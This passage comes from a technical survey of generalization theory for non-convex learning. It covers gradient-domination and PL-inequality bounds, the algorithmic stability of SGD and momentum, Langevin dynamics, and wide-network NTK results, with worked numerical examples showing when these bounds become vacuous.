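Mei and colleagues bound the gradient error by the same amount at every w. Xu and Zeevi get a sharper bound by applying their peeling argument to gradients. They show that the error at w differs from the error at w* by at most about β‖w − w*‖√(d/n), where β limits how fast the gradients of individual examples typically change with w.

Under the PL inequality, the distance from w to the nearest best model is at most ‖∇R(w)‖/μ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives

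‖∇R(w)‖ ≤ ‖∇R_n(w)‖ + (gradient error at w*) + (β/μ)·√(d/n)·‖∇R(w)‖.

Once n is larger than a constant times dβ²/μ², the last term is less than half of the left-hand side and can be absorbed into it. The bound then depends on the dimension only through the noise in the gradient at w*. If the norm of the training gradient is no larger than that noise, the excess risk is of order V/(μn), where V is the mean squared norm of an example's gradient at w*.

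In regression with predictions σ(w·x), V is proportional to the risk of the best model, while the earlier bound uses the largest possible loss. If the best model's risk is 0.01 and the largest possible loss is 1, the new bound is smaller by a factor of 100, and it also removes a logarithmic factor. Xu and Zeevi prove the same rate for gradient descent, provided it starts close enough to w*.

The theorem still requires n to be at least of order d, and when β/μ = 10 the requirement becomes a constant times 100d. Xu and Zeevi note that some linear regression problems need this many examples, so the condition is not just a weakness of the proof.

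*Improved Learning Rates for Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Tang and Liu, 2021) uses the localized bound to analyze SGD. When the best model's risk is of order 1/n or less, the excess risk is at most of order 1/n², up to logarithmic factors. SGD needs about n² steps to reach this rate if the training loss also satisfies the PL inequality, and about n⁴ steps if only the population risk does. More training never worsens these bounds, so they give no reason to stop early.

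In the experiments, test loss kept falling during training, including for a ReLU network with 128 hidden units on MNIST. This agrees with the predicted behavior, but the theorem does not cover the ReLU network. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and a sample size of at least order d, while this network is not smooth and has about 102,000 parameters for 60,000 training images.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

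Hu and Wu (2026), in *Generalization Guarantees of Randomized Block Coordinate Descent for Nonconvex Learning*, extend the gradient method to an algorithm that updates one randomly chosen block of weights at a time. For smooth losses, they bound the average squared population gradient by order d log n/n, which is 0.09 for d = 100 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants. This bound alone does not limit the excess risk, but they also derive excess-risk bounds under gradient domination. They note that dependence on d can make such bounds vacuous, and they remove it for losses with a particular structure by assuming that the eigenvalues of an associated kernel decay quickly.

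Other recent results keep gradient domination but, instead of uniform convergence, assume that replacing one training example barely changes the gradients at the trained model. According to *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026), a 2025 theorem by Zhu and colleagues requires n ≥ 32(L/μ)² log(6/δ) examples, or about 15,300 when L/μ = 10 and δ = 0.05. *Algorithmic Stability I* proves a similar bound in which the required sample size depends on how fast the variance of the gradients grows. Neither sample-size condition depends on the dimension d, but the bounds are small only for algorithms whose gradients are stable.

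### When local minima can differ in quality

*Characterization of Excess Risk for Locally Strongly Convex Population Risk* (Yi, Wang and Ma, 2020) allows the population risk to have bad local minima, which gradient domination excludes. It assumes that the population risk has upward curvature of at least λ in every direction at each local minimum. Wherever the gradient is small, the lowest curvature must be either at least λ or at most −λ, so every saddle point has a direction in which the risk curves clearly downward. The algorithm has to reach a point where the training gradient is close to zero and no direction has clear downward curvature.

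Their proof first shows that, with high probability, the training loss has one local minimum near each population local minimum and no others. Each of these moves only slightly when one example changes, so its expected generalization gap is small. After enough training, the expected excess risk is at most

E[ R_n(local minimum found) − R_n(global minimum) ] + (a term of order KM/√n) + (a term exponentially small in n),

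where K is the number of population local minima and M is the largest possible loss.

The difference in training loss between the two minima is part of the optimization error, and more data or more steps may not remove it. The difference is zero if every local minimum of the training loss is global, and the rate then improves from 1/√n to 1/n, up to logarithms.

The dimension matters mainly for showing that no extra local minima appear. The proof checks a grid of about (3D/r)^d points, where D is the diameter of the weight space and r is the spacing. The chance that the curvature is badly off at a given point falls like exp(−nλ²/(128L²)), where L is a limit on the curvature. The exponential term is therefore small only if

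n/d > 128 · (L/λ)² · log(3D/r).

Yi and colleagues point out that d can grow in proportion to n, a case where the classical √(d/n) bound would not shrink. But the condition requires at least about 500 examples per parameter, because their assumptions imply that λ is at most L and r is at most D/16. If λ is a tenth of L, it requires at least 50,000.

Neural networks cause two further difficulties. Reordering a network's hidden units gives a different weight vector that computes the same function, so a good minimum of a network with ten distinct hidden units has about 3.6 million copies. K is then so large that the KM/√n term is useful only with more than 10^13 examples. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. The minima therefore form continuous curves, and the risk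 has zero curvature along them. Yi and colleagues explicitly exclude problems with such continuous sets of minima.

### Which models satisfy these conditions

A simple linear network shows why many results hold only in part of the weight space. Suppose the network predicts p·q·x when the true value is x, and the inputs have mean square 1. The risk is (pq − 1)², and the squared length of its gradient is 4(p² + q²) times the risk. At p = q = 0 the gradient is zero but the risk is 1, so gradient domination fails. If both weights stay above 1/2, the risk is at most half the squared length of the gradient. In a linear residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input, so p = 1 + u and q = 1 + v, and both weights stay above 1/2 when the corrections u and v are small.

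Foster and colleagues, Xu and Zeevi, and Yi and colleagues list other models for which researchers have proved such conditions. These include phase retrieval, which recovers a signal from measurements that have lost their signs or phases, and matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a matrix that is the product of two thin ones.

| Model | What researchers have proved | Main restrictions |
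|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear models | Gradient domination; one local minimum of the training loss | Correct model, smooth increasing σ, bounded weights |
| Robust regression | Gradient domination; one local minimum of the training loss | Linear model with symmetric noise |
| Phase retrieval and matrix factorization | PL inequality for the population risk | Assumptions on the data; sometimes only near a solution |
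| Matrix completion | No bad local minima of the training loss, with high probability | Low-rank matrix |
| Linear residual networks | PL inequality for the population risk | No nonlinearities; restricted region of weights |
| Networks with one hidden layer | Gradient domination in particular settings | Assumptions on the inputs; sometimes only near a solution |
| Very wide networks | No bad local minima of the training loss | Many more parameters than examples |

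Gradient domination with α = 1 gave the dimension-free rate for generalized linear models. Foster and colleagues say they don't know whether it holds for phase retrieval, matrix factorization or linear residual networks.

Yi and colleagues cite very wide networks as a case where their faster 1/n rate applies, because the training loss has no bad local minima. But their bound also requires isolated minima and hundreds of examples per parameter, whereas very wide networks have more parameters than examples and their minima are generally not isolated. The results on wide networks concern the training loss, so they can remove the optimization error but do not show that a small training gradient implies a small population gradient.

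Gradient domination cannot hold over the whole weight space of a typical deep network, because such networks have stationary points that are not global minima, as Karimi and colleagues note. Setting every weight to zero in a network without bias terms gives one such point. Xu and Zeevi mention empirical evidence that deep networks might satisfy the PL inequality in large regions around their global minima, but nobody has proved this for standard architectures and real data. The inequality is also hard to test. A held-out sample can provide estimates of the population risk and its gradient at the points a training run visits, but the inequality has to hold throughout a region and involves the lowest risk in the class, which is unknown.

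## Can the stability of the training algorithm replace control of the whole class?

Most of the guarantees so far compare training and population performance, or their gradients, over a whole set of models. Algorithmic stability removes the need to choose such a set, because it concerns only how much the trained model changes when one of the n training examples changes. If no single example has much influence, the model cannot have memorized its sample, whatever other models the class contains. This argument does not require a convex loss or a global minimum.

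### Swapping one example

Let A(S) be the model that an algorithm A returns on the sample S. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if

E[ ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z) ] ≤ s

for every example z and every two samples S and S′ that differ in a single example. The expectation is over the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order in which it visits the examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced this notion in 2002.

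The expected generalization gap of such an algorithm is at most s. To prove this, draw a fresh example z′ and let S_i be the sample S with z′ in place of its i-th example z_i. The model A(S) has not seen z′, so its expected loss on z′ is its expected population risk. The model A(S_i) has z′ in its training set. Since z′ and z_i have the same distribution, its expected loss on z′ equals the expected loss of A(S) on z_i. Averaging over i gives

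E[ R(A(S)) − R_n(A(S)) ] = (1/n) Σ E[ ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S_i), z′) ] ≤ s.

Adding the optimization error turns this into an excess-risk bound. The lowest training loss in the class is at most R_n(h*), whose expected value is R(h*), so

expected excess risk ≤ s + expected optimization error.

This has the same form as the classical bound, with s in place of 2ε.

The proof covers only the average over samples, and high-confidence versions are weaker. Suppose s = 1/√n, which is the best level for many convex problems. According to Feldman and Vondrak, the original high-confidence bound from 2002 is at least 4.9 at 95% confidence for every n, so it is vacuous. Their own bound, 8√((2s + 1/n) ln(8/δ)), falls below 1 at about 420,000 examples. They also show that the mean squared gap is at most 16s² + 2/n, so with n = 10,000 and s = 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality limits the gap to 0.19 with 95% confidence.

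### Stochastic gradient descent on convex losses

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied this idea to SGD. They compared two runs with the same random choices, one on S and one on S′. At each step, both runs use the same example with probability 1 − 1/n, and otherwise each uses the example that differs between S and S′. If the slope of the loss is at most L and the step size is α_t, a step on different examples adds at most 2α_tL to the distance between the two weight vectors.

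A step on the same example need not add anything. In one dimension, it multiplies the distance by 1 − α_tℓ″, where ℓ″ is the second derivative of the loss somewhere between the two weights. Suppose the loss is convex and smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most b per unit of distance. Then ℓ″ lies between 0 and b, and the distance cannot grow as long as α_t is at most 2/b. The same is true in any number of dimensions. Multiplying the final distance by L converts it into a difference in loss, so

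s ≤ (2L²/n) · Σ α_t.

The bound depends on the sum of the step sizes, not on the number of parameters. A second pass at the same step size only doubles it. Vansover-Hager and colleagues showed that a second pass can destroy the guarantee, but their result does not apply here because it concerns convex losses with kinks. At a kink, a step on the same example can push two nearby weight vectors apart.

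### The training-time trade-off

Longer training lowers the optimization error but weakens the stability bound. Suppose L = 1 and training starts at most 1 away from a minimizer of the training loss. Let M be the sum of the step sizes. For small steps, the average of the iterates has an optimization error of at most about 1/(2M) and a stability constant of at most about M/n. With n = 10,000:

| M | Optimization error | Stability constant | Excess-risk bound |
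|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0500 | 0.0010 | 0.0510 |
| 71 | 0.0070 | 0.0071 | 0.0141 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.1000 | 0.1005 |

The best value is √(2/n), only a factor of √2 above the 1/√n rate of one-pass SGD. Hardt and colleagues' bound allows any number of passes if the step size shrinks proportionally. A hundred passes require a step size of about 0.00007.

The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² discussed earlier also removes the dependence on training time, because it makes each step on a shared example shrink the distance between the runs. The stability constant is then at most 2L²/(λn) for any number of steps.

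### Why the non-convex bound needs tiny steps

Without convexity, ℓ″ can be as low as −b, so a step on a shared example can multiply the distance by 1 + α_t b, and small differences compound over successive steps. Hardt and colleagues therefore limit the step size at step t to c/t, so that the distance grows by a factor of at most about (T/t_0)^(bc) between step t_0 and step T.

SGD also usually takes many steps before it first meets the example that differs, and until then the two runs are identical. The chance of meeting it within the first t_0 steps is at most t_0/n. For losses between 0 and 1, this leads to

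s ≤ t_0/n + (2L²/(b(n − 1))) · (T/t_0)^(bc).

With the best choice of t_0, the bound becomes

s ≤ ((1 + 1/(bc))/(n − 1)) · (2cL²)^(1/(bc+1)) · T^(bc/(bc+1)).

With b = c = L = 1, n = 50,000 and 100 passes (T = five million steps), T^(1/2)/n is 0.045, and the full bound with constants is 0.126. If bc were 10, T^(10/11)/n would be about 25, which is vacuous. Keeping the exponent at 1/2 requires bc = 1, so a loss with b = 100 needs c = 0.01.

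The step size in this example falls to 0.00002 by the end of the first pass and to 0.0000002 by the end of training. The last 99 passes together add only 4.6 to the sum of the step sizes. Nagarajan and Kolter's sphere experiment uses a constant step size of 0.1, which adds the same amount in 46 steps. At that step size, the distance between the two runs could grow by a factor of about 14,000 in 100 steps, and the stability bound would reach about 1 by the end of the first pass.

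Steps this small also slow down training. In the example, the weights can move at most 16 units in five million steps, and each further unit multiplies the number of steps needed by about 2.7. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017) note in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* that provable convergence to even an approximate stationary point may take exponentially many steps. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* that the image network ResNet-18 converged faster and reached better accuracy on CIFAR-10 with steps proportional to 1/√t than with steps proportional to 1/t.

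The trade-off is therefore worse than in the convex case. Going from 100 to 400 passes doubles the stability bound to 0.25 but adds only 1.4 to the sum of the step sizes.

Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments limit how much a better proof of uniform stability could increase the allowed step sizes. Since s bounds the expected gap for every distribution, and the Inception network had a gap of 0.90 on random labels, SGD with those settings must have an s of about 0.9 or more for the zero-one loss. The definition covers every pair of samples, so the same s applies when the labels are correct and the gap is much smaller. A useful bound for such training runs therefore has to depend on the data.

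Hardt and colleagues' experiments also suggest that typical behaviour is much better than the worst case. They trained pairs of networks on data sets that differed in one example. The distance between each pair's weights grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalization gap on CIFAR-10. The order of the examples mattered too, especially for AlexNet on ImageNet, where the distance grew faster if the differing example came first.

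Some common training methods improve the bound. Weight decay with strength μ replaces b with b − μ, so μ = 0.5 in the running example lowers the exponent of T from 1/2 to 1/3. Dropout and gradient clipping reduce the effective value of L.

The non-convex theorem bounds the generalization gap but not the optimization error, so it gives an excess-risk bound only when the training loss turns out to be small. If the average training loss after those 100 passes were 0.05, the expected population risk and the expected excess risk would both be at most 0.18.

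### Algorithms that reach a global minimum

Charles and Papailiopoulos avoid limits on the step size by assuming that the training loss satisfies the PL inequality with the same constant μ on every sample. They measure stability by removing an example z_i and averaging the change in the loss on z_i.

For exact minimizers, the argument is short. Let w minimize the training loss F on all n examples, and let w′ minimize the training loss G on the n − 1 examples other than z_i. Because nF is the sum of (n − 1)G and the loss on z_i,

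ℓ(w′, z_i) − ℓ(w, z_i) = n[F(w′) − F(w)] + (n − 1)[G(w) − G(w′)].

At w′ the gradient of G is zero, so the gradient of F comes from z_i alone and has length at most L/n. By the PL inequality, F(w′) − F(w) is at most L²/(2μn²). The same reasoning bounds G(w) − G(w′), and the whole difference is at most L²/(μ(n − 1)). Charles and Papailiopoulos's general bound is twice this, plus a term for how far from a global minimum the algorithm stops.

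This argument also bounds the excess risk. Since w′ does not depend on z_i, the expected value of ℓ(w′, z_i) is the expected risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The expected value of ℓ(w, z_i) is the expected minimum training loss, which is at most R(h*). With L = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the expected excess risk is therefore at most 0.0002 in any number of dimensions.

The bound L²/(μn) may not shrink as n grows, because μ can shrink too. One example is linear regression with more features than examples, where the inputs are nearly perpendicular and have squared length q. The PL constant μ of the training loss is then proportional to q/n, and L² is proportional to q, so the bound does not shrink. No better bound on the gap is possible here, because an interpolator that fits label noise of variance σ² has a gap of at least σ².

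If the training loss can reach zero, Charles and Papailiopoulos can replace the PL inequality with the weaker quadratic growth condition, but the bound then falls only as 1/√n. For uniform stability, they also assume that the minimizer for one sample is the closest one to the minimizer for any neighbouring sample. They call this "extremely strict" because it generally fails when there are infinitely many global minima.

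They also construct a simple network on which SGD is stable but full-batch gradient descent is not. Full-batch descent uses every example from the first step, so if it starts near the boundary between two valleys of the loss, changing a single example can change which valley it enters.

### Momentum, homogeneous networks and heavy-tailed noise

Several papers from 2026 relax particular assumptions. One of them, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026), studies momentum methods, which add to each step a decaying sum of past gradients, keeping a fraction m of the previous sum each time. Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum might speed up training but harm generalization. Lei, Wang and Yuan show that for smooth convex losses, momentum worsens the stability bound by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − m)^(3/2), which is about 32 at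 m = 0.9. Smaller steps can compensate. After at least about n/(1 − m) steps, or ten passes over the data at m = 0.9, the excess risk is of order √(R(h*)/n), and of order 1/n if R(h*) is below 1/n. They average stability over samples instead of taking the worst case, and they need no limit on the slope of the loss.

Ma and colleagues use a symmetry of some networks to allow larger step sizes in non-convex training. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by eight and leaves the predicted class unchanged, so only the direction of the weight vector matters for classification. With their loss, the length of the weight vector can shrink like 1/√t, so step sizes of order 1/√t turn its direction by only about 1/t. The older stability argument then applies to the direction.

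Their theorem bounds the gap after rescaling the weights to length 1. It assumes label noise and requires the training loss to stay above half of the lowest achievable risk, which excludes interpolation. For smooth losses, it covers up to about n^(1+1/a) steps on n examples, where a grows with the smoothness constant and the largest loss. With the constants from the paper's example, a is at least 34. Ignoring other constants, 50,000 examples then allow at most 1.4 passes over the data, and two passes require about 16 billion examples, so the theorem permits little data reuse at realistic sample sizes.

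In *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) assume only that the gradient noise has a finite p-th moment, for some p between 1 and 2, instead of finite variance. For smooth non-convex losses, the difference between the population and training gradients is of order n^(−(p−1)/p), plus a term for how much the gradients change when one example changes. The first term does not depend on the dimension. With n = 50,000, it is 0.004 at p = 2 and 0.03 at p = 1.5, ignoring constants. An excess-risk bound would also require gradient domination, which the theorem does not assume.

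| Result | What it bounds | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues, convex | Excess risk | Smooth convex loss with limited slope |
| Hardt and colleagues, non-convex | Gap | Smooth loss with limited slope; steps of at most c/t |
| Charles and Papailiopoulos | Gap; also excess risk at a global minimum | PL inequality for the training loss on every sample |
| Lei and colleagues | Excess risk | Smooth convex loss |
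| Ma and colleagues | Gap, with weights of length 1 | Homogeneous network; label noise; no interpolation |
| Chen and colleagues | Population gradient norm | Smooth loss; finite p-th moment of the gradient noise |

### Adding noise to escape local minima

For general non-convex losses, these results leave the optimization error unbounded. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, bound it by changing the algorithm. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to every step:

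w_(k+1) = w_k − η g_k + √(2η/θ) ξ_k.

Here g_k is an estimate of the training gradient, η is the step size, and ξ_k is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. The parameter θ is the inverse temperature, so a larger θ means less noise. The noise lets the weights escape local minima. In the long run, their distribution approaches the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−θR_n(w)). If θ = 100, the density at a point whose training loss is 0.1 above the minimum is lower than the density at the minimum by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

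Up to constants, the expected excess risk after enough steps is at most the sum of three terms:

- the error from stopping before the weights reach the Gibbs distribution, and from taking steps of finite size;
- the generalization gap of a model drawn from the Gibbs distribution, of order (θ + d)²/(λn);
- the optimization error of such a model, of order d log(θ + 1)/θ.

The constant λ is the spectral gap, the rate at which the influence of the starting point dies out.

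The Gibbs distribution is stable because one example has little influence on it. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, replacing an example changes θR_n by at most θ/n at every w. After normalization, the density changes by a factor of at most e^(2θ/n), so s is at most e^(2θ/n) − 1. With θ = 650 and n = 50,000, this bound is 0.026 in any dimension. Raginsky and colleagues have a larger gap term because they allow unbounded losses, but it does not grow with training time, unlike the non-convex bound for ordinary SGD.

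Their theorem requires the loss to be smooth, meaning that its curvature is bounded everywhere, and dissipative, meaning that far from the origin the gradient always pushes the weights back. Weight decay makes the loss dissipative when the original loss has bounded slope. Smoothness is harder to guarantee for networks with several trained layers. Even the two-weight loss (pq − 1)² violates it, because its curvature grows without limit.

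### Why convergence can take exponentially long

Suppose d = 10 and we want the optimization term to be at most 0.1. Ignoring constants, θ must then be about 650. With that θ, even if λ were 1, reducing the gap term to 0.1 would require 4.4 million examples, and reducing the first term to 0.1 would require a step size of about 10^(−43), even with exact gradients.

In practice λ can be much smaller than 1. To move between valleys, the weights must cross a barrier, and the time this takes grows like exp(θ × height), where the height is the rise in training loss. With θ = 650 and a barrier of height 0.1, that factor is about 10^28. Reducing θ would speed up the crossing, but θ must be larger than the dimension d to keep the optimization term small, so the time is exponential in d for barriers of fixed height. Raginsky and colleagues note that exponential dependence on θ is unavoidable when there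 are several local minima.

Under the general estimate, 1/λ can be exponential in θ + d. Taking θ proportional to log n gives an excess risk that falls only as 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the sample size. The number of steps is a power of n times a factor exponential in d. The algorithm is not fast in the worst case, which is consistent with the hardness results for training networks.

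Raginsky and colleagues also consider a smoothed training loss, for which 1/λ is at most e^(4θγR²)/(θγ) in any dimension. R is the radius of the region over which they smooth, and γ controls how local the smoothing is. But the exponent stays at 4 or below only if the Gaussian smoothing has a standard deviation of at least R, and the final weights then include noise of that size in every coordinate.

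Later work extended this analysis. *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (2017) studies how far the loss is from its minimum, whereas earlier work measured the distance between distributions. *Nonasymptotic estimates for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics under local conditions* (2019) uses local conditions on the loss, and *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Non-Convex Learning* (2019) analyzes a version with momentum. Farghly and Rebeschini proved in 2021 that the generalization gap of Langevin dynamics can stay bounded however long training runs. None of these results removes the time Langevin dynamics needs to cross the barriers between valleys when the loss has several deep ones.

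Noise can also help when it is added only in the proof, not in training. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most √(I/(2n)), where I is the mutual information between the sample and the trained weights. With 50,000 examples, this bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if I is at most 1,000 nats (about 1,440 bits). I can be infinite for ordinary SGD, so *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the actual run with an imaginary noisy one. The noise reduces I but adds a penalty for the resulting change in loss, which is small when the loss is flat in the directions where the noise is large. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the paper's bound exceeds the true gap by only a few percentage points. The bound depends on the curvature of the population risk and on how much the final weights vary between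 training runs, and it does not bound the excess risk.

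## What has been proved for neural networks trained by gradient descent?

Plain gradient descent can make the optimization error small without the exponentially long training that Langevin dynamics may need, provided the network is wide enough. Near its random starting point, a very wide network is almost a linear function of its weights, so its training loss is almost convex there. If some network in this neighbourhood fits the data, gradient descent provably reaches a low training loss without leaving the neighbourhood.

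### Why wide networks are almost linear

Take a two-layer network with m hidden ReLUs,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_s max(0, w_s·x).

Inputs have length 1, and each output weight a_s is fixed at +1 or −1. Training adjusts only the vectors w_s, whose entries start as independent standard Gaussians. For a given input, the output is exactly linear in these weights as long as no unit switches on or off.

Suppose m = 10,000 and every w_s moves by 0.05. About 5,000 units are on for a given input. If their moves all push the output the same way, it changes by 5,000 × 0.05/100 = 2.5, which is enough to fit a label. Only units whose w_s·x starts within 0.05 of zero can switch on or off, and these are about 4% of the total, or 400 units. Each adds at most 0.05/100 to the error of the linear approximation, so the error is at most about 0.2. With a million units, moves of 0.005 change the output just as much,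 and the error is at most about 0.02.

### From a good network nearby to a low risk

The convergence proof for convex losses needs the gradient at w to point far enough away from a better model. Near-linearity restores this property up to a small error, because the squared and logistic losses are convex in the network's output. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, use it for networks of any depth. Let W_t be the weights after t steps of size η, and let V be any fixed weights near the start. If the network is wide enough and the steps are small enough, then

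‖W_(t+1) − V‖² ≤ ‖W_t − V‖² − η R_n(W_t) + 3η R_n(V).

Adding up T of these inequalities gives

average training loss ≤ 3 R_n(V) + ‖W_0 − V‖²/(ηT).

For example, if V is at distance 5 from the initial weights and has a training loss of 0.001, the average training loss is at most 0.028 once ηT reaches 1,000. V need not be a global minimum, and the algorithm doesn't have to find it. The same inequality implies that the weights stay close to V, and therefore inside the region where the network is almost linear.

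One way to get from a low training loss to a low population risk is to prove uniform convergence over a small ball around the starting weights, which do not depend on the data. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) prove in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* that, for two-layer networks of any width, the Rademacher complexity of a ball of radius B is about B/√(2n), provided no single unit's weights move far.

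Another approach is algorithmic stability, which *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) applies to networks with smooth activations. With squared loss, the curvature of the training loss is the sum of a non-negative part and a part of order 1/√m that comes from the network's own curvature. Two training runs on neighbouring samples therefore separate slowly. For example, with a curvature of −0.01 and a step size of 0.1, the distance between them grows by a factor of at most 1.11 in 100 steps. This approach gives an excess risk of order 1/√n for two-layer networks.

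### Early bounds for two-layer networks

The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by taking the inner product of the output's gradients at those inputs, with respect to the weights. In a very wide network it hardly changes during training. For the two-layer network above, its infinite-width limit is

K(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′)) / (2π).

Let H be the n × n matrix of these values for the training inputs and y the vector of labels. Arora and colleagues show that gradient descent moves the weights a total distance of about √(yᵀH⁻¹y). For losses between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1, this leads to

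population risk ≤ √( 2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n ) + (a term of order √(log n/n)).

Anyone can compute the main term from the data before training. If the labels are random signs, yᵀH⁻¹y is at least 2n on average, so the main term is typically about 2 or more, making the bound vacuous. If y = v·x with ‖v‖ = 1, the main term is at most 4.2/√n, or 0.042 for 10,000 examples. In experiments on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the main term and the test error rose in almost the same way as the share of random labels increased.

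The matrix H also explains why random labels take longer to fit. Each step shrinks the error along an eigenvector of H by an amount proportional to its eigenvalue. True labels lie mostly along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread over all the eigenvectors.

The theorem requires that the smallest eigenvalue of H, λ_0, stay above zero and that the width be polynomial in n and 1/λ_0. Arora and colleagues build on an earlier theorem about reaching zero training loss, which requires a width of order n⁶/λ_0⁴. With 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10^18. Li, Guo and colleagues add that λ_0 tends to zero as the sample grows.

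Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, replace λ_0 with a margin γ. They assume that a limited movement of the hidden weights would let the linearized network classify every example correctly with margin γ. This margin cannot exceed 0.5, because half of the units are off for any input. For a training loss of ε and a failure probability of order δ, the required width is

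m ≥ 4096 λ²/γ⁶, where λ = 4( √(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε) )/γ.

The required width now depends on n only through a logarithm, but the constants are enormous. With n = 60,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the condition requires 9 × 10^14 hidden units if γ = 0.1, and 2.3 billion even if γ = 0.5. The bound on the test error is of order 1/(γ²√n). With the paper's constants and the same n, it is about 77 for γ = 0.1 and about 3 for γ = 0.5, so it is vacuous for every possible margin.

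### Deep ReLU networks for classification

Li, Guo and colleagues improve the dependence on n from 1/√n to 1/n and extend the result to deep networks. They assume that the training data have margin γ with respect to the gradient features of the network at its starting weights. For L hidden layers of width m, d inputs and logistic loss, the average population risk over the training run is at most of order

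L⁶/(γ²n),

up to logarithms. The step size must be at most 4/(5L), and training stops when ηT is of order n. With 60,000 examples and three hidden layers, that is about 225,000 full-batch steps.

The faster rate comes from the low training loss. For the logistic loss, the generalization gap is at most about √(R_n)·Rad + Rad², where R_n is the training loss and Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the ball. Rad² is of order 1/n, and R_n is too by the time training stops, so both terms are of order 1/n.

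Earlier proofs for deep networks bounded the effect of a weight change one layer at a time, multiplying by a constant at each layer, so their bounds grew exponentially with the depth L. Li, Guo and colleagues first bound the effect on a finite set of inputs, which requires a width that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. They then choose a set that covers the whole sphere. The number of inputs in this set is exponential in L, but its logarithm is not, so covering the sphere does not make the required width exponential in L.

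The width condition is still far out of reach. Up to logarithms, m must be at least of order

n³ L^16 d/γ⁸.

With n = 60,000, L = 3, d = 784 (the number of pixels in an MNIST image) and γ = 0.1, this is about 7 × 10^32 units per layer. The risk bound is then 1.2, ignoring constants and logarithms, while a network that always outputs zero has a logistic loss of 0.69.

In experiments, two-layer networks with just 128 units had a test error close to 0.15d²/n on synthetic data for which 1/γ grows in proportion to d. This matches the predicted rate, although the theorem does not cover networks of this width.

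### Minimax rates for regression

The classification theorem requires data that a nearby network can separate, which excludes noisy labels. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows noise, for regression with squared loss and smooth, bounded activations. It measures excess risk against the best of all possible functions. The proof compares the trained network with gradient descent in the infinite-width kernel, for which the rates are already known.

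The comparison goes in three steps: from the network to its linear approximation, from there to gradient descent with the network's own kernel, and finally to the infinite-width kernel. The total squared difference is at most of order

C^L d (ηT)⁴/m,

where C is a constant that depends on the activation. A wide enough network therefore inherits the excess risk of the kernel method, which is roughly

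(ηT)^q/n + 1/(ηT)^(2β).

Here β measures how smooth the true function is relative to the kernel, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the kernel's eigenvalues decay. The (ηT)^q/n term comes from fitting noise and grows with training time. The other term is the part of the true function that training has not yet learned. They balance when ηT is n^(1/(2β+q)), which gives an excess risk of order

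n^(−2β/(2β+q)).

This rate is minimax-optimal, so no method can achieve a better rate across all problems that satisfy the same assumptions. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem left the optimization error as a separate term, but here the analysis of gradient descent accounts for it. Training stops early, so the network doesn't have to be close to an ERM.

A companion paper, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proves the same rate for ReLU networks. The dependence on depth is polynomial instead of exponential, but the result requires much higher powers of n.

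| | Deep ReLU classification | Smooth deep regression | Deep ReLU regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data assumption | Margin γ | Smoothness β, capacity q, with 2β + q > 1 | Same as for smooth networks |
| Risk or excess risk | L⁶/(γ²n) | C^(L·max(β,1)) · n^(−2β/(2β+q)) | n^(−2β/(2β+q)) |
| Width | n³L^16 d/γ⁸ | C^L · d · n^((2β+4)/(2β+q)) | L^14 times the larger of L⁸d³n^(7/(2β+q)) and n^((6β+12)/(2β+q)) |
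| Stopping time | ηT of order n | n^(1/(2β+q)) steps | n^(1/(2β+q)) steps |

For β = 1/2 and q = 1, the excess risk falls as 1/√n after about √n steps. But at 95% confidence, the theorem for smooth networks applies only when n is at least about 400 million. At that sample size and with d = 10, the width condition requires about 3 × 10^22 units per layer, before multiplying by the factor C^L. The bound is still vacuous at this sample size because it also contains a factor log⁴(n/δ), which is about 270,000.

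An experiment with five inputs and widths from 64 to 512 better reflects typical behaviour. Wider networks stayed closer to kernel gradient descent throughout training, and their test errors approached the kernel method's.

### What flat minima guarantee

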